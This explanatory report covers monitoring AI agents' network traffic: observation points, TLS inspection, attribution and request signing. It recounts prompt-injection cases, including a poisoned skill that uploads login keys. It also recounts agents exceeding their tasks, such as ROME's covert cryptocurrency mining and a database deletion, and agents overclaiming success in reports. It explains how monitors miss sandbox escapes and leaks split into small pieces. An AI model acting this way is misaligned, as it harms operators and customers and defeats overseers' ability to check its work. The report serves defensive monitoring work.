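# Monitoring the network traffic of AI agents: incident detection, limits on use, contractors and liability

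## What agents send over a network and what counts as an incident

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Its core is a generative model, usually a language model, which produces text. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a payment. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents in much the same way and adds that organisations can deploy them "with little to no human oversight".

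An agent affects the rest of the world mostly by sending messages over a network. The developer is the company that builds the model. The operator runs the agent and gives it its tools and access (one company can be both). An external system is any computer or service outside the environment the operator controls. Monitoring agent traffic means observing the messages that pass between agents and external systems to notice when something has gone wrong. There is now more to notice. According to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

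### A coding agent at work

For example, an engineer at a small online shop might ask a coding agent to fix a checkout page that has stopped showing delivery prices. The shop is the operator. The agent is a program on the engineer's computer, but the model runs on its developer's servers, so the agent must send them a message before it can begin.

That message is an HTTP request, the kind a browser sends when someone submits a web form. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent puts in it: standing instructions, the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and whether it may use the network, and the user's request. A separate header can carry the account's credential. The developer's server streams its reply back in pieces. The reply contains either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to print a file's contents. The agent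 runs that command on the engineer's computer without sending anything over the network, then calls the model again with the output attached.

In the system Bolin describes, each request repeats the whole conversation so far, until the software condenses it to save space. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a request late in the job may hold most of what the agent has read, including any passwords or customer records in the files it opened. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, counts one model call and the tool calls it produces as a step.

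Suppose the files show that the shop uses an outdated package (ready-made code that other programmers publish) to exchange data with its delivery company. The model's next reply is a command to install the newer version. The engineer's computer has the domain name of the package registry but needs its numerical address, so it sends a query to a DNS resolver, a server that translates names into addresses. The shop or its internet provider may run the resolver. The computer then connects to the registry at that address and downloads the package.

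To test the repair, the agent calls the delivery company's pricing service. It sends the weight and postcode from a real order, along with the shop's access key, and gets a price back. It then uploads the changed code to the company that stores the shop's code. Finally, it makes one last model call to write its closing message to the engineer, reporting that delivery prices work again. By this point up to six organisations have handled part of the job, and the agent has sent one of them the postcode of a customer who has never heard of it.

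Other agents divide the work differently. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic of coding agents across 3,114 runs. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model's server because the search ran there. When it fetched a particular page, a DNS lookup and a download appeared on the user's connection.

### Metadata, content and logs

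Traffic metadata are the facts about a communication other than what it says, such as addresses, times and volumes. Traffic content is what it says. For the shop's repair, the two divide roughly like this:

| Message | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Shop to developer; time; size of request and reply | Instructions, the engineer's request, files and command output so far |
| Name lookup | Shop to resolver; time | The domain name |
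| Package download | Shop to registry; a large volume inward | Package name, version and code |
| Pricing request | Shop to delivery company; a short exchange | Access key, weight, postcode, price |
| Upload | Shop to code host; volume outward | The changed code |

The categories in the table overlap somewhat. A domain name, for example, is the content of a lookup, but it also reveals where the next message is going.

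Encryption mostly protects the right-hand column. Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS, a protocol in which the two ends agree on secret keys so that anyone in between sees only scrambled content. Addresses, times and sizes stay visible, because the network needs the addresses to deliver the message and anyone watching can measure when data passes and how much. Name lookups have traditionally been sent unencrypted, though encrypted versions exist. TLS protects a message only in transit, so the developer can still read the prompt it receives, and the delivery company can still read the postcode.

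Encryption does not completely hide agents' activity in transit. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that this activity leaves recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of encrypted traffic. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that recovered the topics of a model's replies from the lengths of the encrypted pieces.

Network traffic leaves no lasting record unless something logs it. A log is a record of events that a program or device makes as they happen, normally with a time for each entry. The shop's firewall might log one line per connection, while the agent's session log holds prompts, commands and outputs. The developer may keep a log that links each model call to an account, and the delivery company may keep one of requests made with the shop's key. No single party holds all of these logs. Srikumar and Nguyen make this point about a bank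 that uses agents to take on new clients, and also argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Network engineers faced a similar problem years ago and turned to sampling, for instance logging one packet (a small unit of traffic) in every thousand. Sampling works well for measuring traffic volume but poorly for catching a single short message that contains a stolen key.

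### What counts as an incident

Published definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition, which covers events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is also based mainly on harm that has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public repository, also accepts near misses. California's SB 53 includes one case that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and materially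 raises the risk of catastrophe.

For monitoring, it is more useful to define an incident broadly, as an event in which an agent causes harm, gains access it was not given, or acts outside its authorised task. A test of actual harm suits courts and statisticians better than someone watching a network. If an agent logs in to a server with a password it found in a file, the watcher cannot yet know whether anyone will be harmed. The broader definition also includes many trivial events. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Agents went beyond the stated scope in 10.20% of the episodes, but across all types of complaint, about nine in ten episodes took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage.

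Incidents come in four kinds, and the shop example can illustrate each. Suppose the shop's firewall log shows that the engineer's computer sent forty megabytes to an unfamiliar address shortly after the package download.

The user may have told the agent to copy the customer list to her own account, which would be misuse by the user. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

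Or the package's documentation may have contained a sentence instructing any AI that read it to send files to that address. Researchers call this hijacking by outside text indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and may act on the wrong part. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data without the user clicking on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, classes that case as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

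The third possibility is that the agent exceeded its task, though nobody asked for the transfer or planted anything. It may have been unable to run its test locally and copied the code to an outside server to get around this. The best-known example of an agent exceeding its task unprompted is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI agents under evaluation. The fourth possibility is an ordinary fault, in which the upload setting holds the address of a backup server that the shop gave up last year. Chocron and colleagues imagine a similar case, where a misconfigured price-monitoring agent swamps another company's service with requests.

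Published taxonomies tend to omit the first kind. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) sorts agents' stray actions into obeying malicious outside instructions, causing harm unintentionally, and doing things irrelevant to the task. Each category is a departure from what the user wanted, so the taxonomy does not cover users who want something harmful. NIST separates attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. It told respondents that it was not seeking comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. A network monitor can hardly exclude misuse, because the server at the far end receives the same forty megabytes whether or not the user intended harm.

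The line between overreach and ordinary fault is also unclear. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. That could count as either. Kumar and colleagues avoid the choice by putting all failures that no adversary triggered in a single class. It holds 92 of their 487 records, 87 of which involved real harm. These figures cover only what people disclosed, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

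### Why traffic alone may not tell the four apart

The metadata could be identical in all four versions of the shop's story. The versions differ in what the engineer typed, what was in the documentation and the settings file, and what the model wrote before it acted. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools before anyone assigns a cause. Some of this information does cross the network, because calls to the model include the conversation. Someone who could read those calls decrypted could often identify the cause, which can only be guessed from patterns in the encrypted traffic.

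Li and colleagues tested how good the guesses are. They gave 13 existing traffic-analysis methods the packet headers, sizes and timings of 209 runs, with the network addresses masked, and had each method classify every run as malicious or benign. Every method scored above 90% accuracy, but 189 of the runs were benign, so a method that answered "benign" every time would have scored 90.4%. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve conspicuous scanning. Those four caught none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), because the encrypted traffic from those runs looked like normal programming.

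The stronger methods did much better, and one caught 85% of the 20 malicious runs with very few false alarms. The sample is small, but a real monitor would normally have the addresses too, which should help. All the malicious runs came from tasks built to represent misuse, so the experiment did not test whether a monitor can tell misuse from hijacking or unprompted overreach, which seems to be the harder problem.

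### Why watch it anyway

Traffic is worth watching because an agent's own reports are unreliable. The closing message to the shop's engineer was written by a model, and such messages are often wrong about the work they describe. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected, a figure that leaves out false reports nobody caught. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of trouble fell. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers now report the problem themselves, as when OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company saw in coding traffic.

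Reports can also be true but omit important information. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how accurately questions about the state of the work could be answered from the full record of a run and from the reports the user saw. Across 37 tasks, accuracy was 40.7 percentage points lower with the reports.

A traffic record does not depend on the agent's account. If the agent's closing message claims that the pricing test succeeded, the record shows whether the shop's computer contacted the delivery company at all. It does not cover work that stayed on the computer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent did change a database's start-up code but wrongly claimed that this had fixed the error. The user discovered the false claim by checking, and a network log would probably not have revealed it.

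*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on a model named ROME, provides the most persuasive example. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. Nothing in the training curves had alerted the team. The engineers matched the firewall's timestamps against the agent's records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a concealed connection to an outside address and diverted processors to mining, though no prompt had requested either. The engineers needed the agent's records as well as the firewall alerts to work out what kind of incident they had.

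NIST asked the public whether there are legal or privacy obstacles to monitoring the environments where agents work, and how anyone could track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), written by NIST staff, reports wide agreement among respondents that established security practice still applies to agents but needs adapting.

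The shop faces four legal questions. The first is whether it may monitor the messages at all, since they include a customer's postcode and another company's replies. The second is whether it may keep what it finds only to stop intrusions, or also to discipline the engineer, train a model or help a prosecutor. The third is who may do the monitoring, since a small shop will probably hire a private contractor, which would then see everything the shop sees. The fourth is who bears the legal risk if the customer objects, or if the contractor mistakes a harmless upload for a theft and the shop cuts off a supplier because of it.

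## Where agent traffic can be observed and what is visible at each point

The answers to all four questions depend partly on where the shop monitors the agent's traffic. A record made on the engineer's computer may contain a customer's postcode, while one made by the internet provider holds little more than network addresses, times and sizes. To see the difference, suppose the forty-megabyte upload went to a public file-sharing site and was sent by a script the agent had started while updating the package.

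*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the cases that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public paste site without permission. The agent already had the right data on its own machine and uploaded it only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

### On the engineer's computer

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call. A monitor that logs system calls would record the script starting, opening the customer list and connecting to the file-sharing site. It would record the same activity whether the agent did the work itself or used a script.

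The agent's own log is coarser, because its smallest unit is one action. Bühler and colleagues give an example involving a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An attacker adds one line to the skill, telling the agent to run a script before it reports. The script uploads the user's private login keys and then carries out the check the user expects. The agent's log shows only a single successful command, while the system calls show a program opening the key file and connecting to an outside host. In the researchers' tests, fixed rules applied to system calls flagged four of five categories of attack through malicious skills and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The tests ran in small, purpose-built virtual machines, so they better support using these rules to vet a skill in advance than to monitor a busy laptop.

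The computer is also the last place where the upload is readable before TLS encrypts it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. The tool copies text as it passes through the encryption library, so it captures model calls in readable form, and it also records the system calls that follow. In one test, a project's documentation led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to send an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. The tool recorded the whole sequence, from the page download to the upload. It slowed three ordinary coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

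Someone has to install all this, and an agent with administrator rights could in principle switch it off. This monitoring also does not capture work that happens elsewhere, such as the web searches that Claude Code runs on the model's server.

### At the tool gateway

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for tool calls. The agent's software sends a request to an MCP server, which queries a database or calls an outside service. An organisation can place a gateway between the agent's software and the server to pass on, refuse or log each call. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends logging every call at the gateway. Without logs, investigators have nothing to trace if an attacker takes over an MCP server and steals files through it.

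In the new version of the protocol, published in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request over the web carries the operation type and tool name in its HTTP headers, the labelled lines before the body of a message. A gateway can therefore count or block calls to a given tool without parsing the body. Servers must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, so a client can't name a harmless tool in the header and call a different one. The headers don't include the arguments, so a gateway that reads only the headers could see that the agent used a search tool but not what it searched for. TLS encrypts the headers, so they help only a gateway that is itself one end of the encrypted connection.

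The shop's tool gateway would have missed the upload, because the script connected straight to the file-sharing site without making an MCP call. It would also miss calls to MCP tools that run on the engineer's computer and exchange messages with the agent without using the network.

### At the egress gateway

An egress gateway is a checkpoint through which an operator routes all traffic leaving its environment. In a small organization, the firewall does this job. The gateway logs the destination, the time, the amount of data and usually the site's name. It may also be able to identify what kind of program is calling, because the first message of a TLS connection differs between programs. Sohail (2026) found in *When Agents Look Like Beacons* that this message identified simulated MCP traffic as coming from a program rather than a browser.

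To read the file itself, the shop would need TLS inspection, which means decrypting traffic at the checkpoint, reading it, and encrypting it again before it travels on. It works like this:

1. The shop creates its own certificate authority. (A certificate is a signed statement that a server really is the site it claims to be, and an authority is whoever signs it.) The shop adds this authority to the list that the engineer's computer trusts.
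2. The script tries to connect to the file-sharing site. The gateway intercepts the attempt and replies in the site's place, with a certificate for the site's name that the shop's authority has just signed.
3. The computer accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection, which ends at the gateway.
4. The gateway opens a second encrypted connection to the real site and checks the real certificate.
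5. It decrypts whatever arrives on the first connection, reads or logs it, encrypts it again and sends it down the second.

Sohail found that sensors could see handshakes, addresses, ports and traffic statistics without this arrangement, and that with it they could read the names of tool calls and their arguments, including terminal commands, database queries and local file paths. The traffic came from a generator imitating agents, but that hardly affects what decryption exposes.

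Inspection has three main drawbacks. The first is that it creates a new store of secrets. The gateway handles every access key and password in readable form, and anything it logs is a second copy that someone could steal. Coding agents make this worse because their model calls repeat the conversation so far, so a log of decrypted calls could hold the same customer record dozens of times. A thief could also target the signing key of the shop's certificate authority, which could be used to impersonate any website to the shop's computers.

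Inspection also breaks some connections. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities, or accept only one particular certificate, so they reject the gateway's certificate and don't connect. Organizations usually exempt the sites those programs use from inspection, which leaves them unable to read traffic to those sites.

Inspection can also expose personal data. A gateway that decrypts everything from the engineer's computer will decrypt her messages to her doctor along with the agent's pricing request and the customer's postcode. The shop could limit this by running the agent on a separate virtual machine and inspecting only that machine's traffic. Even full inspection would not reveal the customer list if the script had encrypted it before sending it, because the gateway would remove only the outer layer of encryption. A later section covers whether the law allows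 these kinds of inspection.

### Beyond the shop's network

Before the upload could start, the computer had to look up the file-sharing site's address. The operator of the DNS resolver that answered can see the name, the time and which computer or network made the request, but not what the script then sent or whether it sent anything. No new lookup occurs if the computer has stored an earlier answer or the script contains a numerical address.

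Encrypting a lookup hides the name from the networks between the computer and the resolver, but the resolver can still read it. If the script used a public resolver over an encrypted connection, its operator would learn the name, and the shop's own resolver would have no record of it.

The internet provider carries the upload but can't read it. TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol, also hides most of the opening exchange, including the server's certificate. The provider can still normally see the name of the requested website, because a single server may host many sites and the computer's first message includes the name unencrypted.

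A newer extension hides this name too. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a proposed standard in March 2026 (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*). The company hosting the website publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS. The computer writes two versions of its first message. It uses the key to encrypt the version with the real site name, then puts it inside the other, which carries only a public name belonging to the hosting company. The host decrypts the inner message and uses it to continue the connection. An observer learns only that someone connected to one of the host's sites. Software that isn't using the extension can send a dummy version of it so that real uses don't stand out.

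This works only if both ends support it, and how much it hides depends on how many sites share the host. As Rescorla and colleagues note, an unencrypted lookup or a recognisable server address can still reveal the site. If the file-sharing site has its own address, the extension hides very little. In the best case for privacy, the provider sees only the shop's address, the host's address, the time and the volume of traffic. It usually can't tell which computer in the shop made the connection, because office computers tend to share one public address.

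The extension can also hide site names from the shop's own firewall. Rescorla and colleagues mention that managed workplaces can disable the extension by policy or intercept and decrypt connections. The extension is meant to protect privacy, but it may lead some employers who had read only site names to read everything. It can also disrupt inspection, because if a proxy doesn't support it, the client may retry or the connection may fail, depending on which certificates the client accepts from the proxy.

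If the agent runs on a rented server, the cloud provider can record flow logs, which list the addresses, ports, times and volumes of connections. These logs can cover traffic between the customer's rented machines, which an internet provider never carries. The cloud provider sees content only if it runs the service where the encryption ends.

At the receiving end, the file-sharing site decrypts the upload and can read the customer list. It cannot see the engineer's request or the documentation the agent read, so it cannot tell why the list was sent, and it may not know that an agent was involved. A receiving system can see even less when requests pass through an MCP server. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), systems behind an MCP server check only that server's identity and cannot see which agent made the request or why. The next section covers the separate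 problem of tying traffic to a particular agent.

| Observation point | Who controls it | What it shows of the upload | What encryption hides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's computer | The shop | The script, the file it opened, the destination; text before encryption | Very little | Work done on other companies' servers |
| Tool gateway | The shop or a supplier | Nothing here; for an MCP call, the tool, arguments and result | Nothing, if TLS ends there | Direct connections; tools on the same computer |
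| Egress gateway, no inspection | The shop | Destination, time, volume, often the site's name | The file; sometimes the site's name | The program responsible; traffic by other routes |
| Egress gateway with TLS inspection | The shop | All of that and the file | Files encrypted before sending | Exempted sites; traffic by other routes |
| DNS resolver | The shop, internet provider or a public service | The site's name, the time, who asked | Nothing in the lookup it answers | The upload itself; addresses already known |
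| Cloud provider, if the agent runs there | The provider; the customer can usually switch on logs | Addresses, ports, time, volume | The file | The program and its purpose |
| Internet provider | The provider | The shop's address, destination, time, volume | The file; the site's name under the newer extension | Which computer sent it |
| Receiving site | The site's owner | The file, the sender's address, any account used | Files encrypted before sending | The agent, its instructions and its reasons |

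### Joining network records to the agent's log

The shop needs the agent's log to explain what the firewall recorded, but Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. Someone also has to match the entries in the agent's log to those in the firewall's log.

The obvious way to trace a connection to an agent is to compare times. That worked for the engineers who investigated ROME because they had a burst of violations to match. It works less well for a single connection. Suppose the engineer was running two agents, one repairing the checkout page and one tidying the customer database. The firewall logged the upload at 14:03:07. The first agent had started a test at 14:03:05, and the second had run a clean-up script at 14:03:06. If the clocks differ by a second or two, either agent could be responsible.

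Zheng and colleagues use three clues together. Their tool tracks which program started which, so it can connect a script to the agent that launched it. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. It also checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply reappear in the system calls. These clues are good for immediate actions, but they are less useful when an agent schedules a script to run hours after the model's reply, because the computer's scheduler then starts the script and the reply is no longer recent.

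Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentLoupe* that existing methods fail in such cases, and propose labelling each exchange with the model. The label passes to the programs that result from the exchange, and then to the files and network connections those programs use. A script the agent wrote in the afternoon would still carry its label at two in the morning. The researchers report that the tool traced delayed attacks of this kind back to the original exchange, with an average slowdown of under 8%.

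Such a label exists only inside one computer, so the firewall's records must be linked to the agent another way. The monitor on the computer can record the port number each connection left from, along with the agent's session identifier, a value that the software creates when a job starts and stores with every record of that job. The firewall logs the same port, so an investigator could trace the forty megabytes to the port, then to the session, and then to the engineer's original request. Without the identifier, the investigator may find the right computer but not know which of the two agents to examine.

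When work crosses company boundaries, the identifier has to be sent with the messages. Earlier versions of MCP could attach a session identifier to each request, but the July version removed it so that any copy of a server could answer any request. The session identifier was already poorly suited to auditing because each server issued its own, so an agent using five servers could have had five unrelated identifiers.

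The Model Context Protocol (MCP) release candidate notes describe a partial substitute, standard field names for trace context, which identifies a chain of related operations. Trace context lets an operator follow a tool call through the agent's software, the MCP server and whatever that server contacts next. The fields are in the body of the message, so a gateway that reads only the new headers would not record them. If a trace covers only one operation, the operator still needs a session identifier to group all the traces from a job. Trace context would not have helped with the shop's upload, because the script never used MCP.

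### Proposed standard records

An identifier is useful only if different products record it the same way. The main effort to standardize these records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out names for recording an agent's operations, but its status is "Development", meaning the names may still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that the conventions for generative AI and for MCP both still had that status in May.

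MCP nevertheless relies on this work. Its July version deprecates its own logging feature, and the release notes direct developers who want structured records to OpenTelemetry. The two don't fully match, because a listing on pkg.go.dev, the Go programming language's package site, includes an OpenTelemetry field for the MCP session identifier, which the newest version of MCP no longer has.

*Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) proposes recording five kinds of security event: the discovery of an agent, the assessment of its risk, its access to data, decisions to allow or block it, and the later movement of information derived from that data. Each record can include identifiers for the session, user, agent, any related event and any chain of cooperating agents. The records are meant to extend existing security formats and could come from network proxies, MCP servers or software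 on the user's computer.

The proposal has little formal standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and was due to expire on 25 June 2026 unless renewed. Even if adopted in its current category, it would be informational and not binding.

The evidence for this idea is thin. Iqbal, who works for the security company Zscaler, tested it on 28 minutes of Zscaler proxy logs from one organisation. Those logs contained 525 network sessions, 57 of which belonged to Cursor, an AI code editor that the organisation did not manage. The draft reports that its method identified all 57 and that network signals can give over 95% accuracy without payloads being read. But the signals include the caller's description of its software and the exact path of each request. TLS encrypts both, so a proxy could log them for a secure connection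 only by decrypting it. The test therefore provides little evidence of what an observer who cannot decrypt the traffic could detect.

Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They argue that the format should include rules from the start on what to log, who may see it and how long to keep it, to protect privacy. Iqbal's draft advises recording metadata without the content of conversations, but it has no fields for access rights or deletion dates. It has a field for how sensitive the data were, and filling that in usually requires examining the data.

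### Using the equipment already there

None of these standards is ready, but the shop already has a firewall. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, an opinion piece by the education-technology developer Justin Philip Flores, argues that ordinary network infrastructure is the sensible place to start. Flores contrasts Alibaba, whose firewall flagged the ROME model's activity, with Anthropic, which had records of break-ins by its models dating back to April but did not discover them until July 2026. Flores discloses an interest, since he wrote a proposed protocol for checking AI output.

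The comparison supports Flores less than he suggests. He says Anthropic's unread records included network logs, so the difference was that Alibaba had a system that raised alerts, while nobody at Anthropic was checking the records. Cryptocurrency mining also generates conspicuous traffic, and Flores accepts that a firewall would miss harms that don't cause a spike in traffic.

Coverage is a better argument for ordinary equipment. A firewall monitors traffic from every program on the network, including an agent that an employee installed without telling anyone, as with Cursor in Iqbal's logs, while a tool gateway covers only the agents that someone has connected to it. A firewall also needs no cooperation from the agent's maker. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) mapped which agents were communicating just by counting delivered and failed messages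 between each pair, though only in a simulation of agents exploring a grid.

The main objection is that one agent action may be spread over many connections that each look harmless. In a run that Bühler and colleagues examined, a single logged action opened 35 connections to look up seven titles in a catalogue of academic papers. Those lookups were innocent, but a theft could be spread out in the same way. A firewall rule that flags any upload over ten megabytes would catch the shop's forty-megabyte upload but miss the same data sent in four hundred uploads of a hundred kilobytes each. In Iqbal's logs, Cursor sent out 56 kilobytes of source code in five requests over about five seconds, and the organisation's data loss prevention tools raised no alert.

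Adding up the traffic to each destination would cover the simplest case. If the agent used several destinations, the shop would have to add up the traffic by session, which again requires the identifier. Iqbal describes harder cases, such as an agent that reads a customer list on Monday and financial data on Tuesday, then sends out a combined analysis on Wednesday, or several agents that each handle one part.

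Leaks are hardest to detect when the agent sends very little data. An agent might reduce a confidential document of 500 kilobytes to a two-kilobyte summary and send that. The summary is too small to detect by traffic volume, and a gateway that decrypts the message and searches for passages from the original will find none, because the wording is new. To recognise the leak, someone would need to see both the document that went into the model and the summary that came out. Both are available on the engineer's computer and to the model's developer. A gateway that decrypts and keeps the model calls would also have both, but it would then be storing every confidential document the agent reads.

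## Tying traffic to an agent and its operator

If a customer on the uploaded list complained to the file-sharing site, the site would have to work out whether an agent had sent the file, and whose agent it was. That second question could mean identifying the program that made the connection, the business that ran it, the person who gave the instructions or the particular job. The delivery company has an easier task, because its pricing service requires the shop's access key. But the key doesn't show whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent used it, and a thief could use it too.

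### Addresses, names and timing

A network address can mislead. An agent on the engineer's computer has the same address as the engineer. An agent on a rented server has the cloud provider's address, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that little ties that address to the business renting the server. Some agents send their traffic through home internet connections. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to decoy websites and found that the hosted versions of two of them, Browser Use and Skyvern, each arrived from more than 30 different networks. The researchers attribute this to residential proxies, services that route traffic through such home connections.

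Programs also send a User-Agent header that names the software, but the sender can write anything in it. In the same experiment, an agent called Crawl4AI gave a false browser version. Even when no deception is intended, an agent may give an ordinary browser's name because it runs inside that browser and needs pages to display properly.

Timing can help identify an agent because some agents pause while a model decides what to do, then act in a quick burst. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each on a test website and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers (programs that copy web pages). Their classifier chose the right category 85.7% of the time using only the timing of a whole visit, and it did worst with people. After only a few requests, its F1 score was about 0.3 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses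 or mislabels cases). The researchers warn that timing changes with the task and the network.

### How a signed request works

A cryptographic signature gives the receiving site something it can check. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published in 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a project at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to apply that standard to agents and other automated traffic. Meunier and Major's draft sets out these steps:

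1. The company that provides the agent creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a file on its website.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software lists the parts it will sign. They must include the name of the site it is contacting and the web address that leads to the key file. The software adds the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
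3. It signs all this with the private key, then sends the signature, the list and the key file's address as three extra headers.
4. The receiving site fetches the key file, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key with the matching identifier.
5. The site reassembles the signed parts from the request it received and checks them against the signature. If someone changed those parts on the way, or signed with a different private key, the check fails.

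A valid signature shows that someone with the company's private key signed those parts of the request. The site can then log, limit or block requests by the address of the key file, much as it now does by network address. Meunier and Major stress that a signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The signature may also cover less than an investigator would want. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The signature never covers the body of a message directly. An agent can add a digest (a short value computed from the body) and sign that, but the draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. So even if the agent's script had signed its upload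 to the file-sharing site, the signature might not prove which file it sent.

Saved keys can also let an attacker impersonate another company. The attacker could publish a key on its own website and sign a request with it, and the receiving site would save the key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but give the address of a well-known agent company. A site that looks up saved keys by identifier alone would accept the signature and blame the company, which would have no way to notice because the site never contacted it. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key together.

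Theft is harder to deal with. A company can delete a stolen key from its file, but sites with a saved copy of the file will keep accepting the key until they refresh that copy.

### Progress and adoption

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's history of the document (2026). It is still a working document and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless someone renews it. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, says the group was due to submit its standards for approval by 30 April 2026, which suggests the work is running late. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), describes a file in which a signing company can state its agent's purpose and expected request rate.

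Some companies already use signatures, although the standard is unfinished. Cloudflare checks for them, and 22.7% of websites used its services in May 2026, according to a count that Fayolle and colleagues cite. Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sent signatures. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that don't use them, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet. Meunier and Major say that most web requests carry no signature.

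### Identifiers for a single agent

Web Bot Auth usually identifies a company, but the original proposal for agent identifiers was more ambitious. In January 2024 the governance researcher Alan Chan and his co-authors suggested in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the organisation that deployed it, with an attached "agent card" for further information. Later that year, in *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. He compared this to aviation, where each Boeing 747 has its own identity and other records apply to all 747s.

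*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares an ID for each agent to the number an operating system gives each running program. That number lets an administrator stop one program without shutting down the computer. With a similar number for each agent, a provider could stop the one causing harm during an incident and leave the rest running.

Developers have since built parts of this. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype that gives an AI system a permanent number and a public profile naming its base model, version and human operator. It is meant for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, so it doesn't help a website identify a visitor. Web Bot Auth does help websites, but it leaves the user and the session unidentified. For the shop's upload, the four possible meanings of "whose agent" come out like this:

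| Target | In the shop's case | What might reveal it to a receiving site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The coding agent, or the script it started | Declared name; traffic patterns | Senders can fake the name, and scripts resemble each other |
| Operator | The shop | An account or access key; a signature, if the shop publishes its own keys | Thieves can use stolen keys |
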